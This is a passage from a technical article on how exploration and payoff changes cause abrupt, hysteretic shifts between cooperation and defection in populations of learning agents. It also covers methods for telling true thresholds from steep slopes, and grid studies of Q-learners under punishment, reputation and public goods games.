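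The jump comes from feedback between the agents' mistakes. When one more percentage point of the population defects, the advantage of cooperating shrinks by 0.03, and under the softmax rule this leads to further defections. At d = 0.2, each extra point of defection leads directly to about 0.11 points more, and the effect soon fades. At d = 0.3, it leads to 0.59 points more. In general, each extra point leads to 3x(1 − x)/d points more, and the fold is where this number reaches 1. From there on, each defection causes at least one more, so a small disturbance no longer dies away.

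Cooperation is the weaker of the two states because a mistake there reduces an agent's payoff less. An agent that defects among cooperators earns 3 instead of 4, while one that cooperates among defectors earns 0 instead of 2. Softmax learners make mistakes more often when the loss is smaller, so exploration wears down the cooperative state first, even though cooperators earn twice as much as defectors.

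The payoffs never changed. Mutual cooperation still gives each agent a payoff of 4 and is still a Nash equilibrium. Someone who monitored only the rewards would have no reason to expect a collapse.

Lowering d again does not bring cooperation back. At d = 0.2, the population would need to start above 73.5% cooperation to recover, and cooperation is now close to zero. Raising d doesn't help either, because it pushes cooperation towards 50% but never past it, and recovery requires more than two-thirds at any exploration rate. This is an extreme form of hysteresis, because no exploration rate restores cooperation.

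A population can also cross the threshold without a change in d, because only the ratio of payoffs to exploration matters. *Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games* (Wolpert, Harré and colleagues, 2010) points out that multiplying a player's payoffs by a constant has the same effect on the equilibrium as changing how precisely that player chooses. With d fixed at 0.25, the stag hunters cooperate at a rate of almost 98%, but cutting every payoff by a little over 22% would end cooperation. A shortage that shrinks all rewards in proportion could do this, even though it leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged.

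### Which games have a jump?

Kianercy and Galstyan worked out the critical exploration rates for all games with two players and two actions. For identical agents, a jump requires the slope of the payoff advantage, A = R − S − T + P, to be positive, meaning that cooperating becomes more attractive as more agents cooperate. There can be several rest points only if the exploration rate d is below A/4, and a fold occurs where Ax(1 − x) = d. In the example A is 3, which guarantees a single rest point when d is above 0.75. The actual threshold is much lower because the break-even point, two-thirds, is well away from one-half.

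A one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma has no such jump. In Kianercy and Galstyan's example (T = 4, R = 3, P = 2, S = 0), defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, and the learning dynamics have exactly one rest point at each exploration rate. Cooperation rises gradually from almost zero towards 50% as agents explore more.

This result depends on how agents explore. A common alternative to softmax is ε-greedy exploration, in which an agent picks at random a fraction ε of the time and otherwise picks the action with the highest estimated value. Geng and colleagues studied ε-greedy learners in a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating has a cost c and gives the other player a benefit b. They found that agents with optimistic initial estimates can get stuck cooperating most of the time if ε is below 1 − √(c/b), or about 55% when the benefit is five times the cost. These agents explore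 too little to correct their estimates and learn that defection has a higher payoff. Cooperation disappears when ε is above the threshold. A game with the same payoffs can therefore have a critical exploration rate under one learning rule but not under another.

Even among stag hunts, the type of transition depends on the payoffs. If the payoff for mutual defection in the worked example were 1 instead of 2, the advantage of cooperating would be 2x − 1 and the break-even point would be one-half. Cooperation would then fall continuously to 50% as d rose to 0.5, steeply near the end but without a jump. This is a *pitchfork bifurcation*, in which the two stable states merge with the unstable one between them. It happens only when the two actions are exactly balanced, so most coordination games have a jump.

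The jump can also favour cooperation. In Kianercy and Galstyan's own stag hunt, R = 6, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 2, so the break-even point is 40%. Solving their equation for this game shows that the defecting state vanishes at a threshold of d ≈ 0.73, where the share of stag hunters jumps from about 18% to 98%.

When two players explore at different rates, their learning can have several rest points even if the game has only one Nash equilibrium. In one of Kianercy and Galstyan's examples, the first player has an action that is always better, while the second wants to coordinate. If the first player explores very little, it nearly always takes its better action, and there is one rest point. If it explores somewhat more, two additional rest points appear, and at still higher exploration rates they vanish. A list of a game's Nash equilibria can therefore miss some of the states in which learners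 may settle.

### Gains and losses without limit

Leonardos and Piliouras proved that temporary exploration can lower or raise a group's payoff by an arbitrarily large factor. Their proof of the loss uses a family of stag hunts with R = 2M, S = 0, T = 2M − 1 and P = 2, where M can be any large number. The worked example is the case M = 2. The advantage of cooperating is 3x − 2 for every M, so the cooperative state always vanishes at d ≈ 0.321. But the loss grows with M, so the position of a threshold does not indicate how much payoff is at stake. Once exploration has stopped, agents that would have earned 2M each earn only 2. With M = 100, their payoff falls from 200 to 2.

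To produce the gain, they raise the sucker's payoff from 0 to 1.5 and change nothing else in the game. The advantage of cooperating becomes 1.5x − 0.5, so cooperating breaks even at x = 1/3. A population stuck in defection now jumps from 12% cooperation to 99.8% when d passes about 0.16, and it keeps cooperating after exploration stops. Its payoff rises from 2 to 2M.

A single explorer can cause either result, but it has to explore more. In the worked example, suppose that one of the two agents explores and the other always takes the action that currently pays more. The second agent keeps cooperating as long as the first cooperates at least two-thirds of the time. The first agent does so until its exploration rate reaches 1.44, more than four times the threshold for two agents that explore equally. The second agent then switches to defection, and the first soon follows.

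These jumps can happen even when each agent learns well. Leonardos and Piliouras also show that each agent's total regret stays below a fixed limit in any game. Regret is the difference between what an agent earned (including the entropy bonus) and what it would have earned with the best fixed mixture of actions in hindsight. An agent can have low regret while the group loses most of its payoff, because this comparison leaves the other agents' behaviour unchanged.

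Whether a jump can be undone depends on the geometry of the equilibria. Leonardos and Piliouras plot every equilibrium against the two agents' exploration rates, which gives a folded surface. In a stag hunt like the worked example, this surface has two separate pieces. The cooperative piece ends at the fold, and only the defecting piece continues to high exploration. If exploration rises past the fold, the pair jumps to the defecting piece and stays there when exploration declines.

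In the Battle of the Sexes, two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. The game's equilibrium surface can be a single connected piece, and the result then depends on when and how much both players explore. In simulations, Leonardos and Piliouras raised and lowered one agent's exploration in the same way each time and tried two different schedules for the other agent. The pair moved permanently to a different equilibrium under only one of those schedules.

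They also simulated two agents with ten actions each, in a game where a single function with values up to 10 tracks both agents' incentives. Runs started near each of the 100 possible action combinations. After a period of strong exploration, all runs ended at the best combination. When one agent explored less, all runs ended at a combination with a value of 9.56, even those that had started near the best one. In both cases, exploration had erased the influence of the starting point.

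Some researchers have proposed causing such jumps on purpose. *Catastrophe by Design in Population Games* (Leonardos, Sakos and colleagues, 2020) considers investors who are locked into a wasteful technology because everyone else uses it. A temporary tax on the returns from both technologies has the same effect as more exploration. The policy never has to favour one technology over the other. In the paper's illustration, the share invested in the wasteful technology falls from 69% to 15% as the tax passes its critical level, and then to zero after the tax ends. *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017) gives a two-player example in which only one player's exploration rate rises and then returns to its initial value of 1. That player chooses its first action 5% of the time at the beginning and more than 99% of the time at the end.

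Wolpert and colleagues use the same effect to move players from a poor equilibrium to a better one. They also warn that near an edge of the surface, a little outside noise may push players off, and restoring the old conditions will not bring them back. They suggest that a society may do better to stay away from such edges, even if that lowers total payoffs.

### When exploration rescues cooperation

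Exploration can help cooperators in a social dilemma too. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied two learners whose actions change their environment in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*. While the environment is prosperous, the learners play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a cooperator loses 1 and gives the other player 5. If either defects, the environment degrades and both earn nothing until it recovers, with a 5% chance of recovery each round. The agents use an *actor–critic* method, in which one part of the learner estimates the long-run value of each action and another adjusts its behaviour. The rest points have the same softmax form as before, with long-run values in place of immediate payoffs.

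With a discount factor of 0.9 and an exploration rate of 0.5, both cooperation and defection are stable, and about half of all starting points lead to each. At an exploration rate of 1.5, the defecting state no longer exists and every starting point leads to cooperation. More exploration makes agents defect less consistently, so the environment stays prosperous for longer, which makes cooperating more valuable.

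Why does exploration help here and do harm in the worked stag hunt? The answer lies in which action pays more when everyone chooses at random. Heavy exploration brings all agents close to a 50/50 mixture, whatever they did before. As it subsides, they follow the payoffs from there. If cooperating pays more at 50/50, they end up cooperating, and otherwise they end up defecting. For a stag hunt the condition for cooperation is

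R + S > T + P.

Game theorists call the favoured outcome *risk-dominant*. In the worked example the sums are 4 for cooperation and 5 for defection, so defection is risk-dominant. The sums are 6 and 5 in Kianercy and Galstyan's stag hunt, and 5.5 and 5 in the second game of Leonardos and Piliouras (with M = 2), so cooperation is risk-dominant in both.

In games with a changing environment, comparing cooperation with defection has to include future rewards, so the discount factor can change which is better. In Geng and colleagues' game, cooperating in a 50/50 population lowers the immediate reward by 1. It raises expected future reward by about 1.10 with a discount factor of 0.9, but only about 0.56 with a discount factor of 0.5. The break-even level of cooperation is therefore higher at 0.5 (64%) than at 0.9 (48%). Solving their equations for two players who behave alike gives the following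 jumps as exploration increases.

| Discount factor | Exploration rate at the jump | Cooperation before | Cooperation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 40% | almost 100% |
| 0.9 | 4.66 | 98% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 93% | 23% |

The pair in the first row starts out defecting, and the pairs in the other two rows start out cooperating. The immediate payoffs are the same in all three. Patient agents stop defecting at roughly the same exploration rate at which impatient agents stop cooperating.

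The second row shows that even patient agents can explore too much. When exploration exceeds 4.66, cooperation collapses, the agents behave almost randomly, and the environment is usually degraded. If exploration then falls below about 1.96, cooperation jumps back up, because the 50/50 mixture lies on the cooperative side of the break-even point. A designer who wants to protect cooperation among such agents can therefore aim for exploration between about 0.9 and 1.96, where cooperation is the only stable outcome.

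Exploration can also make learning settle when it otherwise would not. Geng and colleagues simulated a game of pure competition in which one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ, and these roles change with the environment. Without exploration and with a discount factor of 0.95, tiny differences between starting points grew until the paths were unrelated. With an exploration rate of 0.1, all ten sampled paths reached the same equilibrium.

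In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 900 agents on a grid played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma while all learning through one shared neural network, and cooperation fell as exploration during training increased. The equation, by contrast, predicts that exploration raises cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. However, these agents could see their neighbours' last moves and gave great weight to future rewards, so the one-shot payoffs don't capture their incentives. The study also measured cooperation at the same low exploration rate in every run, so the differences came from how much the agents had explored earlier.

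For learners of this kind, the effect of exploration depends on what they can observe as well as on the game they play. When the network also received the current exploration rate and a signal of how far training had progressed, with the same rewards and learning algorithm, cooperation no longer fell with more exploration and even rose slightly.

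## How can a real threshold be told from a steep slope?

With an equation for the learning dynamics, researchers can calculate where a jump occurs. Without one, they usually have a plot of average cooperation against a control parameter, with a sharp drop somewhere in the curve. The drop may be a jump, a continuous transition or a steep but gradual decline.

The design of the experiment can also create the appearance of a jump or hide a real one. If the parameter values are far apart, a gentle decline between two of them can look like a jump. If separate runs collapse at slightly different values, their average declines smoothly even though every run jumped. A handful of runs may miss a rare collapse, and in a small population chance blurs the curve. Smoothing a plotted curve also makes any jump look more gradual. Rao and Huang (2026), in *Simplicial closure fragments the explosive cooperation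 transitions in higher-order public goods games*, averaged their plotted curves over three neighbouring parameter values for clarity, but they did not rely on those curves alone to classify the transitions.

### Finer spacing and larger populations

The easiest test is to repeat the sweep with smaller steps around the drop. On a smooth slope, the difference between neighbouring points shrinks in proportion to the step, while at a jump it stays the same. At a continuous transition of the directed percolation type, the difference shrinks more slowly than the step, because cooperation falls to zero as the distance to the threshold raised to a power of about 0.58. If this power law held over a whole sweep, the last of ten equal steps would remove 26% of the initial cooperation, which could easily be mistaken for a jump. The last of a hundred steps would remove 7%, and the last of a thousand 2%.

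Finer steps stop helping once random variation blurs the curve. De Oliveira, da Luz and Fiore (2015) explain in *Generic finite size scaling for discontinuous nonequilibrium phase transitions into absorbing states* that even a true jump becomes a continuous curve in a finite system. The next test is therefore to enlarge the population and see whether the drop sharpens.

The theory of *finite-size scaling* predicts by how much. According to *Critical behavior of nonequilibrium models with infinitely many absorbing states*, the size of a grid matters near a continuous transition only through the combination

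Δ · L^(1/ν),

where Δ is the distance from the threshold and L is the side length of the grid. The correlation-length exponent ν describes how quickly the patches of correlated behaviour grow as the system approaches the threshold. If L becomes four times as large, Δ must shrink by a factor of 4^(1/ν) to keep the combination the same. For directed percolation in two dimensions, *Universal scaling behavior of non-equilibrium phase transitions* lists ν = 0.733 ± 0.008. Widening a grid from 50 × 50 to 200 × 200 should therefore narrow the blurred zone around the threshold by a factor of 4^(1/0.733), or about 6.6.

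A jump sharpens faster as the grid grows. In five grid models of chemical reactions and populations, de Oliveira and colleagues found that the width of the blurred zone is inversely proportional to the number of sites, so here it shrinks 16-fold. A smooth slope stops narrowing once the population is large enough for chance to average out. The last column below is calculated for a zone 0.08 wide on the smaller grid.

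| Type of change | Narrowing from 50 × 50 to 200 × 200 | Width on the larger grid |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth slope | none | 0.08 |
| Continuous transition (directed percolation) | 6.6-fold | 0.012 |
| Jump | 16-fold | 0.005 |

The last two would be indistinguishable in a sweep with steps of 0.02, so larger populations also need smaller steps. In a continuous transition, the blurred zone narrows as the population grows, but the rest of the curve keeps its shape.

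Saif and Gade (2009), in *Dynamic Phase Transition in Prisoner's Dilemma on a Lattice with Stochastic Modifications*, show how much work it takes to tell a threshold from a steep slope convincingly. Their agents copy the most successful neighbour, but each cooperator also turns into a defector with probability p at every step. Grids of 60 × 60 and 1,000 discarded steps were enough for a rough map of the outcomes, but to locate one threshold precisely, they used grids of up to 512 × 512 and discarded a million steps. This put the threshold at p = 0.2708 ± 0.0005. When they rescaled the curves for different grid sizes using the exponents of directed percolation, the curves coincided. Their value for the exponent ν was 0.736.

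In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the curves for grids between 30 × 30 and 50 × 50 nearly coincide. The paper presents this as evidence that the collapse is not an artefact of small populations, but a smooth slope would also produce similar curves at different sizes, so the result does not establish a threshold.

The boundary between cooperation and conflict can also sharpen in populations without a grid, for other reasons. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, every population passes through a stage in which hardly any agents forgive a defection. Whether it ends in cooperation or conflict depends on the share of agents that still reliably return cooperation at that stage. This share varies less from run to run in larger populations, so repeated runs end the same way. If sampling variation alone explains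 the sharpening, going from 10 to 1,000 agents should make the boundary about ten times narrower.

Finite-size scaling can also mislead when the range of sizes is small. De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, placed language-model agents on grids and asked each to choose "yes" or "no" after seeing its neighbours' choices. The study varied the sampling temperature, which sets how random a model's answers are. For one model, fluctuations in the average answer peaked at a certain temperature, and the peak grew with grid size with an exponent of 1.75 ± 0.13. This matches the exponent of 1.75 for the Ising model, the standard physical model of neighbours that align with one another. But the agents' answers hardly depended on their neighbours. The model had a strong preference for one answer, which faded quickly as the temperature rose, and De Nobili concludes that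 the match is a coincidence. It is therefore worth checking directly whether agents respond to one another before interpreting an exponent.

These grids had sides of only 10 to 24, because language models are expensive to run. Each run on a grid of side L took 2L⁴ model calls, so increasing the side from 50 to 200 would take 256 times as many calls.

### Two outcomes behind one average

*Dynamics of collective action to conserve a large common-pool resource* models a population whose average level of cooperation can hide differences between local clusters. The model has 1,089 agents in a network, each with 16 neighbours on average. An agent's level of cooperation ranges from −1 (full defection) to 1 (full cooperation), and the average starts at −0.25. Agents adjust their level after meeting a neighbour, while an outside influence, representing factors such as regulation and media coverage,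 pushes everyone slightly towards cooperation. Clusters of like-minded agents soon form, and behaviour then changes mainly at the borders between them, where even a weak outside influence can determine which way agents shift.

At the standard strength of this influence, 0.05, the network always ends in full cooperation. At 0.0103, most networks reach one of the two extremes, with about half at each, so the average over many networks settles near zero. That average could be mistaken for a population of agents that each cooperate partially. The standard deviation in the paper doesn't show the split, because it measures differences between agents in the same network, and these also disappear as the agents come to agree. The standard deviation between networks would be close to 1, the highest possible value. Only a plot of how many networks are at each level of cooperation makes the split visible.

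Detecting a split like this requires many runs. If each run has a 20% chance of collapsing, there is an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that none of ten runs with different random seeds will collapse, and a 27% chance that exactly one will, which is easy to dismiss as a fluke. With fifty runs, the chance of seeing no collapse falls to about 1 in 70,000. Ten runs without a collapse show only that the probability of collapse is below 26%, at 95% confidence.

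With thousands of runs, the shape of the distribution can help distinguish a jump from a continuous transition. Rao and Huang simulated public goods games in pairs and in groups of three, with 3,000 runs close to each transition. In one version, each additional cooperator in a group of three added less to the return than the one before. The runs formed a single peak at intermediate cooperation, as expected for a continuous transition. In another version, each additional cooperator added more. When the groups were random, most runs ended close to full cooperation or full defection, which suggests a jump.

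A third result fits neither type. When the members of each group of three were also linked in pairs, the same increasing returns led to a broad spread of outcomes. Clusters of cooperators survived more easily in this network, but they rarely set off a cascade through the whole population. A mean-field calculation that uses only the number of pairs and groups would miss this difference, because both networks had the same number of each.

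A statistical test can replace judgement by eye. Hartigan's dip test measures the largest gap between the observed distribution and the best-fitting distribution with a single peak. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, applied it to 80 training runs of a small language model and found that the results formed two clusters (p < 0.001). They also trained models of different sizes to add long numbers. As size increased, the most common accuracy jumped, while the average rose more smoothly because the share of successful runs grew gradually. These experiments tested skills rather than cooperation, but in both cases the apparent position of a jump depends partly on chance if each setting is run only once.

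In a small population, two peaks in the distribution of cooperation across runs can come from a jump or from a continuous transition, near which cooperators may die out by chance in some runs and survive in others. As the population grows, the two peaks at a jump become narrower and stay apart, whereas in directed percolation, a type of continuous transition, the upper peak moves towards zero. The directed percolation exponents imply that cooperation in the surviving runs at the threshold falls by about two-thirds when the grid widens from 50 × 50 to 200 × 200.

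One of the peaks may also disappear as the network grows. The supplement to the common-pool resource paper describes a similar split, in runs that start with more defection, as a finite-size effect. In a much larger network, random differences would largely average out, so nearly all runs from the same kind of start should end in the same state. The other state could still be stable, but these starts would rarely lead to it.

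### Sweeping up and down

Experimenters look for such a hidden state by sweeping the control parameter up and then down, starting each run from the final state of the previous one. In a bistable population, the upward and downward curves form a loop. In *Diffusion-induced instabilities promote cooperation in eco-evolutionary networks* (2026), cooperators and defectors in a public goods game spread at different rates. As the ratio of these rates rises, clusters of high and low cooperation suddenly appear at about 17.55. Once they exist, they can persist at ratios of 11 and even 8.6. An upward sweep alone would suggest a single threshold at 17.55.

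Rao and Huang made such sweeps in steps of 0.02. With diminishing returns, they saw no loop. With increasing returns and random groups, the loop was wide and did not shrink when they raised the number of agents from 500 to 800. In the network with linked groups, the loop was much narrower. An increase of only 1.6 times is a fairly weak test of whether the loops would last in large populations.

In a fast sweep, the population can lag behind the changing parameter, as it may have done in Hintze and Adami's simulations. This lag can make a hysteresis loop too wide, or create one where there is no bistability. Slowing the sweep helps to check for this, because a loop caused only by lag will shrink towards nothing.

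Small populations cause the opposite error. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) describes people who either work independently or rely on AI, and its theory predicts folds at 0.791 and 0.957 for one set of parameters. In simulations, chance carried small populations into the other state before they reached a fold, which narrowed the loop. The measured switching points approached the predicted ones as the population grew from 500 to 4,000. With a very slow sweep, a small population would have time to cross back and forth at every setting, and the loop would disappear. The width of a loop is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the population size and sweep speed.

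### Longer runs and other starting points

A threshold estimated from short runs can be in the wrong place. Saif and Gade found that cooperation at their threshold decays roughly as t^(−0.45), which would leave about 4% of the initial cooperation after 1,000 steps and about 0.2% after a million. Someone who stopped at 1,000 steps could mistake this slow decline for lasting cooperation. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the curve is a straight line at the threshold, bends down towards zero on one side of it, and levels off on the other.

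Stopping a run too early can also make a population that would become cooperative look like a failure. In *Emergence of cooperation*, cooperation sometimes takes about 100,000 steps to become dominant. For grid models, Perc and colleagues report that accurate results need between 1,000 and a million steps, on grids with sides of 400 to 7,200. They also warn that a losing strategy can survive for a very long time in favourable patches if conditions differ permanently from place to place.

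In small populations, a longer run does not always give a better answer. If there is an absorbing state, which the population cannot leave once it enters, chance will eventually take the population there, even at settings where a large population would cooperate almost indefinitely. De Oliveira and colleagues avoid this by returning the simulation to an earlier active state whenever it is about to be absorbed. This lets them measure how the population behaves before absorption.

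The chance switching between stable states that Geng and colleagues found in a stag hunt causes a related problem. The switching rate falls exponentially with the number of interactions that learners average over before each update. Suppose learners who average over 10 interactions switch once in 1,000 updates. With 20 interactions, they would switch only about once in a million updates. In a run of 100,000 updates, learners would switch about 100 times in the first case. In the second, they would probably not switch at all, so the outcome would look permanent even though the game is the same.

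Random starts can miss stable mixtures of strategies, as they did on the small grid in the game with a punishment fund. Starting from several chosen states can reveal these mixtures. Perc and colleagues therefore recommend letting each mixture develop separately and then making them compete. In one example, they filled half of a 2,400 × 2,400 grid with defectors, cooperators and loners, who stay out of the game for a small but certain payoff. The other half held defectors, cooperators and two kinds of tolerant players, who contribute only if their group has few enough defectors.

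After 20,000 steps, when both mixtures had settled, the border between them was opened. At a multiplication factor of 2.80, the mixture with loners took over the whole grid, and at 2.81, the mixture with tolerant players did. Each mixture was stable on its own at both values, so watching either one alone would not have revealed the threshold.

### Thresholds for ten or fifty agents

A threshold in the strict sense exists only in the limit of an infinite population, not in a population of ten or fifty agents that choose with some randomness. If the agents explore, the population eventually visits every possible state, and its long-run average changes smoothly with the payoffs. If they only copy one another, the probability of ending in each absorbing state changes smoothly with the payoffs.

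The population size needed to come close to that limit varies widely, so no fixed number of agents can be assumed to be large enough. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied simulated language-model agents that earn points by choosing the same word as their partner. In small groups, chance helped decide which word won. Above a certain size, the same word won every time, but that size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the pair of words.

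A simple alternative is to define the threshold as the point where average cooperation crosses 50%. In *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026), this works well for one learning rule in a public goods game. The curves for groups of 10, 50, 100 and 200 agents differ in steepness, but all cross 50% where the multiplication factor equals the group size, which is the break-even point for contributing. However, the crossing alone does not show that the shift is abrupt.

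For a group of fixed size, the probability of collapse is more useful. The experimenter specifies the starting state, the length of a run and the level of cooperation that counts as a collapse, then measures the share of runs that collapse at each value of the control parameter. The threshold is the value at which half the runs collapse, and its width is the range over which the share moves between 10% and 90%. If this range is narrow, a small change in conditions can determine whether the group collapses, whatever type of transition an infinite population would have. Repeating the runs from a collapsed state shows at which values the group recovers.

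Someone responsible for such a group would not want to operate near the 50% point. They need to know where the probability of collapse first exceeds the level they can accept, and a low limit takes many runs to verify. For example, showing with 95% confidence that the probability is below 1% takes about 300 runs with no collapses.

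## What happens when reinforcement learners are tested across many environments?

Few experiments with reinforcement learners include enough runs to pass such tests. Experiments with *tabular Q-learners* come closest. These agents store their estimates in a small table, with one entry for each action in each situation. Updating the table takes so little compute that researchers can run 10,000 agents for 10 million steps at many settings. Deep reinforcement learners use a neural network instead of a table. They can act in much more complex environments, but each training run takes more compute, so researchers test fewer settings.

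Three grid studies of tabular learners use the same learning rate (0.1), discount factor (0.9) and exploration rate (1%), so the differences between their results probably come from the games. Cooperation rises abruptly when agents can punish one another or have reputations, but it starts gradually in a public goods game.

### Punishment

*Emergence of cooperation under punishment* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) places learners on a 100 × 100 grid, where each plays a Prisoner's Dilemma with its four nearest neighbours. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two defectors get 0. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 1 + b and the cooperator loses b. The temptation b is 0.1 in most runs. Each agent knows how many of its neighbours and itself cooperated in the last round, so its table has six rows, for zero to five cooperators, and two columns, for cooperating and defecting. In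 each round, a cooperator has a 20% chance of punishing its defecting neighbours. Each punishment reduces the defector's payoff by p and the punisher's by c.

Without punishment, about 47% of these agents cooperate. When punishers lose little payoff by punishing, cooperation rises smoothly with the fine. When they lose a lot, almost everyone defects until the fine reaches a threshold, where cooperation jumps to a high level. With a loss of 0.4 to the punisher, cooperation died out in runs with fines of 0.60, 0.61 and 0.62, but recovered at 0.63, 0.64 and 0.65. Below the threshold, agents cooperate less than they would without punishment.

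The evidence for a true jump is fairly strong. With a fine of 1 and a cost of 0.525, one of Zhao and colleagues' runs ended in cooperation and another in defection. When they kept the fine at 1, raised the cost from 0 to 1 and then lowered it again, the curves for rising and falling cost formed a hysteresis loop. Cooperation also dropped abruptly as the temptation b rose in every curve they plotted.

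Snapshots of the grid show how a population comes to cooperate or defect. For about 10,000 steps, the agents have no clear preference. They then learn that defecting brings more reward, and cooperation falls. If a cluster of cooperators survives and becomes large enough, it keeps growing, merges with others and takes over the grid. Otherwise, cooperation disappears. Physicists call this process *nucleation*, and it is also how droplets form in a vapour.

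In the runs where cooperation won, agents had learned to cooperate if they saw at least two cooperators, counting themselves, and to defect otherwise. A defector at the edge of a cluster of cooperators often has two cooperating neighbours, so it switches to cooperation and the cluster expands. Zhao and colleagues also started a run with a round patch of cooperators surrounded by defectors, and the patch kept growing.

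### Reputation

The agents in *Emergence of cooperation* play the same game on a grid of the same size, but they have reputations and cannot punish. An agent's reputation lies between 0 and 1, rising each time the agent cooperates and falling each time it defects. The better the reputations of an agent's neighbours, the more weight the agent gives to their average payoff and the less to its own.

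Populations could reach full cooperation at temptations up to 0.42, with at least 20 runs at each setting. At 0.45 and 0.47, some runs ended in cooperation and others in defection. The cooperative runs at 0.47 levelled off at about 80% cooperation. At higher temptations, every population ended in defection.

A short calculation in the paper shows how the agents support one another. Let r be the average reputation of an agent's neighbours. Cooperating instead of defecting lowers the agent's own average payoff by b. It raises the average payoff of its neighbours by (1 + b)/4, because each of them has four partners. The change in the agent's weighted reward is therefore

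−(1 − r)b + r(1 + b)/4,

which is positive if r is above 4b/(1 + 5b). In the long run, steady cooperators have a reputation of 1 and steady defectors a reputation of 0, so r becomes the share of neighbours that cooperate. The table shows the immediate gain from cooperating at two temptations.

| Cooperating neighbours | Gain at b = 0.30 | Gain at b = 0.47 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.30 | −0.47 |
| 1 | −0.14 | −0.26 |
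| 2 | +0.01 | −0.05 |
| 3 | +0.17 | +0.16 |
| 4 | +0.33 | +0.37 |

Two cooperating neighbours are enough to make cooperation worthwhile if b is below 1/3, and three are needed above that. The population still reached full cooperation at b = 0.42. As in Szabó and Tőke's copying model, the value at which the ranking of local payoffs changes differs from the threshold for the whole population.

The evidence for hysteresis is weaker here than in the punishment model. Simulations from random starts end in one of two outcomes, but the hysteresis loop in the paper comes from an approximate calculation, in which the jump occurs at about 0.45.

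In the runs that ended in defection, agents were rarely in neighbourhoods with three or more cooperators, so their estimates for those neighbourhoods stayed close to the random starting values. Because they had too little experience to learn whether cooperation works among cooperators, introducing a patch of cooperators from outside might be enough to change their behaviour.

The threshold also depends on how the agents learn. At a temptation of 0.42, a higher learning rate moved the population from cooperation to defection, because new rewards overwrote past experience too quickly. A higher discount factor favoured cooperation. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents in several other games also cooperate most when they learn slowly and value future rewards.

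### A gradual start

In *Cooperation in Public Goods Games*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found a threshold with a gradual start. Each agent on their grid starts a public goods game with its four neighbours, so it takes part in five games and can act differently in each. Contributing costs 1, and every contribution returns an amount g to the agent that started the game. Only that agent learns from the result. If g is below 1, contributing loses money in the short run. Agents choose based on their own last action and how many others contributed.

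Cooperation appeared when g rose above about 0.533. Agents that copied one another in the same groups needed a value of about 0.96.

Li and colleagues explain the lower threshold by comparing two habits. Suppose an agent that has been defecting sees one other member contribute. It can continue to defect, in which case everyone soon defects and earns nothing. Or the two can take turns. The agent then contributes alone in one round, which earns it g − 1, and benefits from the other's contribution in the next, which earns it g. With a discount factor γ, taking turns is better if

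g − 1 + γg > 0, or g > 1/(1 + γ).

For γ = 0.9, this gives a predicted threshold of 0.526. Exploration sometimes interrupts the exchange, and accounting for these interruptions raises the prediction to 0.531, very close to the simulated value.

The paper's abstract describes this transition as abrupt, and Zheng and colleagues repeat this in their review. But the transition is continuous according to the paper's own analysis, and the curve, though steep, has no jump. Just above the threshold, at g = 0.534, defection in the whole group is still the most common situation. The way cooperation varies with grid size near the threshold also supports a continuous transition.

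Cooperation rises steeply again around g = 0.80, and the nature of this change is unclear. Between the two rises, more and less cooperative agents alternate in a chessboard pattern, which is visible only in averages over long periods and fits properly only on grids with an even width. Li and colleagues placed the second transition where the curves for odd and even widths cross, but they call this a conjecture and have no theory for it.

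### What separates a jump from a gradual change?

The likely explanation is that cooperation needs a critical mass in some games but not in others. In the public goods game, two agents that take turns already do better than two defectors, so cooperation can start in one group and spread. In the reputation model, a lone cooperator always loses, and cooperating benefits an agent only once several neighbours do it too.

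Costly punishment creates the same kind of mutual support, as it did in Hintze and Adami's model. When punishment costs 0.525, a cooperator with four defecting neighbours spends an average of 0.42 per round on it. Each neighbour that switches to cooperating raises the advantage of cooperating by 0.2(p + c), where p is the fine and c is the cost, or about 0.3 with a fine of 1. Without punishment, the immediate gain from defecting is the same whatever the neighbours do.

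The fine provides some of this support even when the cost of punishing is low, but cooperation then changes smoothly. A high cost makes near-universal defection a stable alternative. A low cost probably doesn't, because it leaves isolated cooperators almost as well off as they would be without punishment, when nearly half the agents cooperate.

A comparison in *An Evolutionary Computation Framework for Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Mean-Field Environmental Feedback* supports this explanation. Its learners share a resource that grows when enough of them cooperate. As the resource changes, the payoffs shift between a Prisoner's Dilemma and a game in which cooperating always gives the higher payoff. In one version, a richer resource makes defection more attractive, and populations from different starting points approach similar levels of cooperation. The other version swaps the two games, so a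 richer resource makes cooperation more attractive. Populations then reach either high cooperation with a rich resource or low cooperation with a depleted one, depending on where they start.

The resource grows only while the share of cooperators is above 1/(1 + θ), where θ is the strength of the feedback. This threshold is 91% for θ = 0.1 and 33% for θ = 2. Even at θ = 2, a population that began with little cooperation and a poor resource ended in depletion. These results come from a mean-field equation at three values of θ, so they show that two outcomes are possible but not where an abrupt shift between them occurs.

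A need for critical mass also makes the measured threshold depend on grid size. Suppose each 100 × 100 area has a 50% chance of producing a cluster large enough to grow. A 400 × 400 grid contains 16 such areas. If they are independent, the chance that at least one produces a growing cluster is 99.998%, and that cluster can then spread to the rest. Settings that look bistable on the smaller grid would almost always lead to cooperation on the larger one. The punishment and reputation results come from 100 × 100 grids, so their thresholds might move on larger grids. A better test for a large population would be to start with a big patch of cooperators and find the setting at which it stops growing.

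### Scarcity and aggression

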